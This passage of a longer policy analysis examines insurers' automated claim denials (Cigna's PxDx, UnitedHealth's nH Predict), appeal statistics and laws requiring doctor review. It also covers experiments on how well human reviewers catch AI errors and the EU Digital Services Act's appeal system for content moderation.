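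Reviewing a claim individually before denying it can cost a few hundred dollars, former insurance executives told ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023. For small bills, it was cheaper to pay without review. To make denying them worthwhile, Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna hired in 2010 to find savings, created a list of tests and the diagnoses that justify each one. In this system, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), software marks a claim for denial if its test and diagnosis don't match the list, and a medical director signs a whole batch of denials at once. A doctor who used to work for Cigna told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took only ten seconds.

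In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system. Internal documents show that it estimated adding the test to the list would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An individual review would have cost more than that, so the denials would save money only if doctors signed them without reading the files.

### An average of 1.2 seconds

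Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica took the average from internal spreadsheets that tracked the doctors' speed. At that rate, 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours. One medical director signed 121,000 of them, roughly 3,000 every working day, which would have taken about 40 hours over the two months.

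The doctors signed denials in batches, so the average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't mean that anybody looked at each one for that long. Even if the true average were ten times as long, a doctor would have had only 12 seconds per claim, too little to read a medical record.

Cigna disputes much of this. *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, published by The Cigna Group, describes PxDx as simple code matching, without AI, for about 50 low-cost procedures. The company says that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, that patients have already had the treatment, and that doctors' offices can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also says that network doctors should not bill patients for the refused amount, and that the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans.

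If the 94% held in early 2022, the software paid about 4.7 million claims in the two months when the insurer's doctors signed 300,000 denials. Those payments reached the treating doctors faster because no human was involved, and there was little reason for a medical director to read bills that the insurer was going to pay anyway.

In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. They wrote that medical directors check the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. That list does not include the patient's medical records, so the two sides may disagree mainly about whether what the doctors did counts as a review. Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims.

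The filing belongs to a proposed class action in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the main claim, for unpaid benefits, but let some patients pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed to finish their arguments over whether the case can proceed for a whole class of patients in March 2027. The court has not decided whether PxDx was lawful.

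Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed a PxDx denial of a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. He then asked for an external review, in which an outside doctor read his record and found the test necessary. Cigna paid seven months after the test. He eventually reached someone with the authority to help, but few people would spend seven months on a $350 bill, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

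### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

Delay is more dangerous when the insurer stops paying during treatment. Gene Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to traditional government Medicare. He broke his leg and ankle in 2022, aged 91, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

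His estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with six million others in a database. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined employees who did not follow them. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

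Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary behind the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a 20-day prediction. If the target worked as described, a reviewer who granted one patient five extra days would have missed it unless other patients left early. Even with full medical records and plenty of time, the reviewer would have had little freedom to disagree with the software.

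The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is an allegation. The plaintiffs inferred it from their belief that patients win more than 90% of appeals. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but their source for that figure covers plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which are a different kind of insurance.

The court has let the plaintiffs pursue breach of contract claims because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about nH Predict's design, its oversight and the performance targets for staff, but not its source code. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions. It cites a Senate investigation that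 found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but other changes could have contributed.

UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had taken part in decisions to end coverage, so a shortage of people is not the main issue in this case. In the latest step on record, on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

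### Four in five appeals succeed

The newest national figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

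It is tempting to conclude that four in five denials were wrong. But the figures support a much weaker claim:

- About 470,000 denials led to an appeal, and insurers reversed about 380,000 of them.
- Those reversals make up 9% of all denials.
- Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million, so their error rate is unknown.

The error rate would be 9% if all the denials that weren't appealed were correct, and 98% if they were all wrong. The true rate is probably well inside this range, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to help. Some reversals also don't mean the insurer made a mistake, because, as KFF points out, the first request may have lacked documents that the patient's doctor supplied later.

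Reversal rates also vary widely between organisations. Kaiser reversed 51% of the denials that its members appealed, and Centene reversed 95.5%. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior approval for far fewer services, the rate was 28.7% in 2022.

Medicare could narrow the range of 9% to 98% by having independent doctors review a few hundred randomly chosen denials that nobody appealed, much as Michigan reviewed its fraud findings.

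### If patients appealed half of all denials

Suppose an appeal takes a clinician one hour and each clinician can spend 1,600 hours a year on appeals. The ratio between the two columns below doesn't depend on these assumptions.

| Medicare Advantage, 4.1 million denials a year | 11.5% appealed | 50% appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals a year | about 470,000 | 2.05 million |
| Clinicians needed | about 295 | about 1,280 |
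| Time per appeal with 295 clinicians | 1 hour | 14 minutes |
| Appeals still waiting after a year if each takes an hour | none | about 1.6 million |

Insurers would need more than four times as many clinicians. With the present number, they would have to either rush reviews or let the queue grow rapidly, as the imaginary delivery platform did with its four reviewers.

The industry could afford the extra staff. At $150 an hour, they would cost about $240 million a year, or roughly $7 for each of the 33 million people in these plans. Finding almost 1,000 additional experienced clinicians would be harder. Approving more care would also probably cost far more than reviewing the appeals. If 80.7% of the additional appeals succeeded, insurers would have to approve nearly 1.3 million more requests a year. The success rate would probably fall as people with weaker cases began to appeal, but approving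 even half that many requests would be expensive.

For small claims, the cost of reviewing appeals could make denials pointless. Cigna estimated that denying claims for the nerve test would save $2.4 million. If each appeal costs $200 to review, half of appeals succeed, and 5% of patients appeal, reviews and repaid claims would cost about $240,000. If half of patients appeal, they would cost $2.38 million, and Cigna would gain almost nothing over its earlier practice of paying for the test without review.

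A rise in appeals could improve decisions without a larger appeals office, because insurers would have a reason to stop issuing denials they expect to be overturned. They could ask for a missing document before refusing, or stop requiring approval for services they nearly always end up covering. UnitedHealth had already reduced the number of services that need approval and exempted some doctors with good records, though KFF does not attribute this to appeals.

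### Appeals written by AI

Appealing a denial used to take hours of reading and writing, often by somebody who was ill. AI now does much of this work. Counterforce Health, a non-profit in North Carolina, offers a free tool that reads the denial letter and searches the patient's policy for grounds to challenge it, according to POZ, a health magazine. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes Claimable, a company founded in 2023 that uses a language model trained on insurance law, legal precedents and medical literature. Sheer Health combines AI with human helpers and charges patients who want it to handle the dispute for them.

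These tools can also draw on appeals that other people have won. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, gives the example of an insurer that requires an X-ray before an MRI scan. If a California regulator has already overturned such a decision, the AI can reuse the regulator's wording. Australians who fought Robodebt could not draw on earlier wins in this way, because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions.

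A Pennsylvania patient named Reisen used Counterforce's AI tool after her insurer refused to cover her ADHD medication. The tool wrote an 11-page letter, which she sent to the state's insurance regulator, and her third appeal succeeded, according to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025). The insurer said that AI had not influenced the outcome and that a reviewer had overlooked her ADHD diagnosis. If so, she needed only a reviewer who read her file properly, though the letter may have helped by getting the insurer to look again.

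One success doesn't show that AI has raised the overall appeal rate. In Medicare Advantage that rate was 7.5% in 2019, 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, so most of the rise came before these tools were widely available. National figures for 2025 and 2026 would be a better test. Still, a scenario with one appeal for every two denials is plausible. Unell cites a 2026 Commonwealth Fund survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance, in which 21% reported a denial in their family within the past year and about half of those had appealed. But PYMNTS reports that fewer than 1% of patients appeal denied claims. People probably forget small denials and remember the ones they fought, which would explain part of the gap.

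PYMNTS reports that insurers use AI to process and deny claims faster, and that hospitals have responded with AI tools to manage approvals and appeals. Insurers complain that hospitals' AI billing tools could add billions to health costs, while the companies that make the tools blame the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). There is much less public evidence on how often insurers use AI to answer appeals.

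AI could answer many appeals without weakening the human safeguard if insurers let it approve them but not refuse them. Suppose patients appeal half of all denials and AI approves the 80.7% of appeals that human reviewers would have approved. Clinicians would then have about 400,000 appeals left to review, which at an hour each would take 250 people, fewer than the 295 in the earlier calculation. But the insurer would still have to pay for the care. An insurer trying to limit spending may prefer to use AI to write more persuasive refusals, and a clinician can sign a polished draft as quickly as Cigna's doctors signed their batches.

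### Laws that require a doctor

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. Any AI tool an insurer uses in its reviews must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. This last rule addresses the main complaint about nH Predict, that it assesses patients by what happened to others.

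But California already required a qualified professional to make these decisions when Cigna used PxDx. The patients suing Cigna argue that the batch signatures broke that rule. If the court accepts Cigna's view that checking codes against a policy is a medical review, an insurer could use much the same procedure under SB 1120.

State law may also help people with Medicare Advantage plans very little. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them. Federal guidance from 2024, quoted in UnitedHealth's *Letter from Defendants* (2025), lets these insurers use an algorithm to assist with decisions if they ensure it follows the coverage rules. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that Congress has been considering AI legislation, which could change both state and federal rules.

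The federal WISeR pilot extends advance approval in traditional Medicare to services such as skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies run the reviews with the help of AI, but only a licensed clinician may refuse a request. The companies earn a share of what their reviews save Medicare, so the clinician's employer has a reason to prefer refusals. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation show that Palantir, a data analysis company, belongs to the consortium running the Arizona reviews, according to *New Report* (Madley and Wolf, 2026), a summary of research by an advocacy group.

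SB 1120 sets no minimum review time and no limit on a doctor's caseload, and there is no sign that WISeR or any other state's law does either. California does limit how long insurers can take to answer requests for approval. These deadlines protect patients from delay, but when an insurer has too few doctors, they also encourage those doctors to sign faster.

A minimum review time would have made PxDx impossible in its 2022 form. At five minutes each, the 300,000 denials that took 100 hours would have taken 25,000, which is two months of full-time work for almost 80 doctors. Muney objected to hiring many more medical directors because it would add administrative cost to medicine without making it more efficient. He also argued that everybody gains when insurers refuse unneeded care, because it holds down the cost of insurance. That argument has merit for a vitamin D test that would not change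 anyone's treatment.

Insurers could also get round a minimum review time by leaving a file open for five minutes. A limit on the number of denials each doctor may sign in a day would be harder to evade and would not affect automatic approvals. Neither rule would guarantee a good review, since attentive reviewers also miss errors, but a doctor signing 3,000 denials a day has too little time to catch them.

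Lawmakers could avoid wasting doctors' time by treating coding problems separately. An insurer can send a wrongly coded claim back to the doctor's office for correction without declaring the test medically unnecessary. Medicare's automatic checks already block such claims without a ruling on medical need, according to ProPublica. Insurers would then need their own doctors only for medical disagreements, and could give them time to read the file.

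## Experiments on people who review AI decisions

Reviewers with far more time than Cigna's doctors may still miss errors. Laws on human review are based on the assumption that a person with enough time and authority will notice when a machine is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people tasks that the researchers already know the answers to. In most of these experiments, reviewers catch some errors, miss many others and change some correct answers. The most encouraging result comes from social workers who had information the software lacked.

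### Professionals who knew the AI was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

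A third of the professionals worked without AI. The others saw an AI's grade for each applicant, with a breakdown of what had raised or lowered it. Half of this group had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the other half had one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned those with the biased one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

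The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always agreeing with it. But the biased AI still influenced them, since professionals working alone slightly favoured women, while those with the biased AI favoured men. Those given the biased AI followed it as often as others followed the fair one, so the warning gave little protection. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

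In interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. The biased AI predicted performance slightly better than the fair one, so a reviewer whose pay depended on results had a reason to accept its bias. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), argues for going beyond human checks.

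The stakes were only a few euros, and participants saw just six facts about each applicant, whom they could not call with questions. The experiment therefore tests whether people resist a bias they know about, but provides little evidence about whether they would find a fact missing from the file. A University of Washington experiment on hiring had a similar result. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and their choices reflected the racial bias in a simulated AI's suggestions.

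### Copying errors and rule errors

A wrong number should be easier to catch than bias, because the reviewer can check it against the source. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people recruited online checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, with the original table on the screen. After three opening tables, everyone checked seven more, in which the researchers had planted four errors.

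Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. In one table, 79% of participants rejected a correct AI figure that only someone who knew a technical distinction could recognize as right. Current AI rarely miscopies a digit, so its errors are more likely to involve rules, or facts outside the file. Reviewers need expertise as well as time to catch those errors.

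Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They let more errors through, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence of automation bias (too much trust in a computer's advice). But they rejected fewer correct figures, and were 68% accurate overall, compared with 66% for the others. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

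The participants were untrained and were paid about £2, and trained staff should do better on the rules. The AI also got four answers in seven wrong, and no organisation would knowingly deploy one with that error rate.

### Social workers who knew more than the algorithm

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 real cases. In one US county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30%. In a random selection of cases, the teams could consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20. The algorithm used past child welfare records to estimate how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The teams were free to ignore the score.

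Children in the cases with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the other cases, although the teams ordered no more investigations overall. The teams did not simply investigate the cases with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to piece together a family's history and could discuss what had changed since the last report. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

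Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries because, for legal and practical reasons, they could not let the algorithm decide any cases by itself.

The social workers had the caller's account of what had just happened, which the score left out, while the hiring professionals had only the six facts that the AI had already graded. A reviewer who phones a suspended driver gains the same kind of extra information as the social workers. However, the county had three or four teams working every weekday, and its algorithm advised them instead of deciding first. An organisation with a handful of staff could not review every case this way, but it could review disputed ones.

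### One wrong decision in 200

Reviewers can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who checks them all catches 60% of the errors (30) but wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions (about 100).

errors corrected = 50 × 0.60 = 30

correct decisions overturned = 9,950 × 0.01 = 99.5

The reviewer makes about 130 changes, of which 30 correct an error and about 100 introduce one. Because the reviewer also misses 20 of the AI's 50 errors, the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to about 120. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the AI gets more than one decision in 61 wrong. If the AI becomes more accurate from one year to the next, a reviewer who used to reduce errors could start adding to them while being just as careful.

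This count treats all errors as equally bad. If the 10,000 decisions are all refusals of a benefit, the reviewer grants it to 30 people who are entitled to it and 100 who are not. Review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a wrongful payment, which is plausible when the money pays somebody's rent.

An organisation can also review more selectively. The last row of the table shows the results if half of the people with a wrong decision appeal, along with 5% of those with a correct one.

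| Review of 10,000 decisions | Reviews needed | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer checks everything | 10,000 | 30 | about 100 | about 120 |
| A second reviewer must agree to each change | at least 10,130 | 18 | about 1 | about 33 |
| One reviewer checks appeals only | about 520 | 15 | about 5 | about 40 |

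About one appealed decision in 21 is wrong, compared with one in 200 overall, so three in four of the reviewer's changes are improvements. Reviewing only appeals takes about a twentieth of the work of checking every decision, which suits a small team. But 35 people are still left with a wrong decision, 25 of them because they never appealed.

The second reviewer decides without knowing what the first one decided. This prevents nearly all wrongful changes but also blocks 12 of the 30 corrections. The organisation would have to mix the 130 cases with others so that the second reviewer couldn't tell which ones a colleague wanted to change. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they rely on the same records, as Uber's pair in Kraków did.

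### How rarity affects detection

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare than when they are common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it among radiologists and airport baggage screeners. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. The miss rate was lower when half of the cells were cancerous.

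Combining several people's answers usually improves accuracy, but here a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a typical student did. If each of three people independently has a probability *p* of being right, then:

chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers each catch 80% of errors, a majority vote among them catches 90%. If each catches only 40%, the vote catches 35%. Adding reviewers therefore makes detection worse when most of them would miss the error.

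The students were looking at cells rather than checking an AI, and 10% is 20 times one in 200. Studies of people supervising machines give less consistent results. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people detected more of a system's failures when it failed more often, but always fewer than people who did the task by hand. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the system's reliability had no clear overall effect on how often people rejected its wrong advice. Only participants who got the most detailed information about the advice rejected wrong advice less often when the system was more reliable.

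People looking for something rare also raise fewer false alarms, so they would make fewer wrongful changes. If the imaginary reviewer caught 30% of errors and overturned only 0.3% of correct decisions, 15 changes would help and 30 would harm. Thirty harmful changes is much better than 100, but the AI would still do better alone. Wrongful changes are also unlikely to disappear, because people tend to trust very reliable systems less than they should, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*.

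None of these experiments used an error rate as low as one in 200, because testing it would have taken too long. Each participant would have to review 4,000 cases to see 20 errors, which would take 61 hours at the pace of Beck and colleagues' participants, who spent about 55 seconds on each table. But an organisation with a real review team could collect this evidence in a few weeks.

### Losing the skill to check

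In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the hardest work and little chance to practice it. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to operators, who must also take over when the machine fails, using skills they no longer exercise. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where the first operators of automated systems had learned by running them manually. Later operators would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

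The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

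The fall could have other causes. Poland suspended its colon screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free time to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been hurrying or seeing different patients. The researchers adjusted for differences in patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Doctors using the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Lost skill can't easily explain that, unless the doctors had become too inattentive for the AI to make up for it. The researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about the study.

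A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, and the differences were not statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors found more while using the AI, but the trial did not show that they learned anything lasting from it.

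This is not a direct replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would help a company that abandons its AI, but not one whose staff must take over at once when its AI breaks down.

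Both groups of doctors also kept doing every colonoscopy themselves, using the AI as an additional check. In a benefits office whose AI settles 95% of claims, staff no longer handle ordinary claims, and new recruits may never assess one. Neither study covers this situation, which is closer to the one Bainbridge described.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and drew on such findings to conclude that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect. He thinks the policies can also do harm by legitimising flawed systems. By promising that a person will have the final say, an agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm that it couldn't otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of the managers and suppliers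 who chose the system.

Green and Yiling Chen had studied the problem in an earlier experiment on decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Showing people an algorithm's risk score widened the racial disparity in their decisions in some conditions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The signatures of Cigna's doctors fit Green's argument well, since they made automatic denials look like medical judgements.

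He would still allow human review, but he wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that their planned form of oversight works. They would have to submit that evidence for public approval before they start. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* makes a similar demand of the EU.

The child protection trial is good evidence that people can usefully exercise discretion alongside an algorithm. It also meets Green's demand for evidence, because the researchers measured what happened to the children. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so the failures they find may not carry over to experienced staff dealing with a real claimant. The best reply to Green is therefore to find forms of review that work and require organisations to use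 them.

### Review designs that could help

Explaining the AI's recommendations to reviewers is a popular remedy, but the results are mixed. The European hiring professionals saw how each fact had affected an applicant's grade, and the biased AI still swayed them. In the experiment described by The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. But *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in its title, from an experiment on parole decisions. Explaining how fair an AI's recommendations are may help more than explaining how it works.

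Better evidence supports seeded test cases, which are cases with known answers that an organisation can mix into reviewers' normal work. Epping and colleagues tried them with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. One image in three was a test case, and participants learned the right answer after each one. Among the ordinary images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the test cases did too, people missed well over a third of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images. When half of the test cases were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

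That trade is worth making in cancer screening. It could be harmful with an AI that errs once in 200 decisions, because reviewers already make more wrongful changes than useful ones. An organisation could combine test cases with a blind second decision, which filters out most wrongful changes. Test cases also let the organisation measure how many errors its reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points.

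The same researchers got their best results by asking people how likely each cell was to be cancerous instead of asking yes or no. They averaged nine people's answers and used the test cases to correct them. In one set of answers, about 75% of the cells that the group rated 29% to 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous, so the correction raised such ratings. When 20% of the test cases were cancerous, this method reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Few organisations could afford nine reviewers per case, but even one reviewer could give a probability, and the organisation could send the uncertain cases to a colleague.

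Reviewers could also decide before they see the AI's answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their minds. This order lets a researcher count how often advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. But no participants saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first improves decisions. Deciding first also takes as long as doing the work without AI, so a small team could do it only for a sample of cases or for appeals.

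None of these experiments tests a limit on caseloads. The case for a limit depends on a reasonable assumption in Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the one before. Suppose 10% of an AI's drafts contain an error, a fifth of those errors are undetectable, and every five minutes of review halves the number of detectable errors that remain. Then 6% of drafts are still wrong after five minutes, 4% after ten and 3% after 15. In this example, a limit that guaranteed ten minutes per case would let reviewers catch three-quarters of the detectable errors. The benefit also depends on how well reviewers use the time. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent as long on the answers they got wrong as on those they got right.

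In a letter on the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors regularly work with the AI switched off to preserve their skills, and that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. Switching the AI off regularly is sensible, but the Polish centres were already doing something close to it. They switched the AI on and off by date, and doctors performed 47% of their examinations without it during the months when detection fell. If that fall was a real loss of skill, working some days without AI did not prevent it.

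Rotation may matter more in an office where AI has taken over whole cases, because staff there would otherwise get no practice. A benefits office could give each reviewer a few ordinary claims a week to assess from scratch, then compare the results with the AI's. The office would learn whether its staff could still do the work, and it could check the disagreements for AI errors.

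## Appeals against automated content moderation in the EU

On some of the largest social media platforms, software makes most of the decisions to remove posts, hide them or suspend accounts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) allows this but requires companies to involve people when users complain. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts what a machine may decide in the first place, the Act relies on review after the machine has decided. In the second half of 2025, large platforms decided more than 45 million complaints, far more than reviewers handled in any of the earlier cases.

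### A reason, a complaint and an outside opinion

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to send users a "statement of reasons" when it restricts their content or account. In it, the platform must name the rule it applied and disclose any use of automation. Platforms also submit these statements to a public database, which the European Commission describes in *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

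Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must explain its answer and promptly reverse its original decision if the complaint shows it was wrong. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

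This requirement is weaker than review by a person. It doesn't specify how many complaints one employee may supervise or how much of each decision must come from a human. A company could argue that it complies if software proposes an answer to every complaint and staff look only at the uncertain ones.

Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified outside body. The platform must engage with that body in good faith, but its decision is not binding. Article 12, included in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, also gives users a general right to contact the company by some means that does not rely only on automated tools.

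### What TikTok and Meta report

Large platforms must publish moderation figures twice a year, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. The table covers the second half of 2025. Most of its figures come from *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a study by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. The decision totals and automated shares come from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, share moderators.

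| July–December 2025, EU | TikTok | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on the platform's own initiative | 258.7 million | 171.8 million | 55.9 million |
| Share marked fully automated in the EU database | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Complaints | 15.4 million | 6.6 million | 8.7 million |
| Complaints per thousand decisions | 60 | 39 | 155 |
| Reversal rate | 46% | 30% | 40% |
| Median time to decide a complaint | 1.9 hours | 1.1 hours | 12 minutes |
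| Moderators for EU languages | 3,674 | 7,704 (shared) | 7,704 (shared) |
| Complaints per moderator | about 4,200 | about 2,000 (both platforms) | about 2,000 (both platforms) |

Together the three platforms reversed about 12.6 million decisions in six months. Most people who complained got an answer the same day, faster than at any benefits office or insurer in the earlier cases. Other platforms do worse. X took a median of more than four days and reversed its decision in only 6% of complaints, mainly because it left about 70% of them undecided. It reversed its decision in about a fifth of the complaints it did decide.

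### What the totals hide

Companies count automation so differently that their reported shares of automated decisions are not comparable. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their own reports, but they marked none of their decisions in the EU database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, yet dated practically all of them to the day the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

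Even the number of decisions is uncertain. TikTok sent 169 million statements of reasons to the database, about 90 million fewer than the number of decisions in its own report. The lower number gives a rate of 91 complaints per thousand decisions instead of 60. The rates in the table are also approximate because some complaints concern decisions that began with a user's report, and the totals leave out those decisions.

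A low complaint rate doesn't show that ordinary users are content, because many moderation decisions on some platforms target spam and fake accounts. Somebody who runs thousands of fake accounts may never contest their removal. Scams, fake accounts and prohibited products account for 93% of the decisions LinkedIn makes on its own initiative and 90% of those X makes. On Facebook, 68% of decisions restrict an account instead of a post. Facebook also puts 70% of its decisions in a category called "other", so nobody can calculate a separate complaint rate for its ordinary users.

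People who complain are also more likely than others to have a good case, as with patients who appeal insurance denials, so we can't infer from TikTok's 46% reversal rate how many of its uncontested decisions were wrong. But the number of reversals casts doubt on TikTok's claim, reported by Social Media Today, that 97.6% of its automated decisions in that half-year were confirmed as correct. If 2.4% of all its decisions had been wrong, that would be about 6.2 million, yet TikTok reversed 7.1 million after complaints alone. The two figures need not match, because some of those reversals concerned human decisions or posts TikTok had left up. However, users contested only a small share of decisions and probably did not find every mistake.

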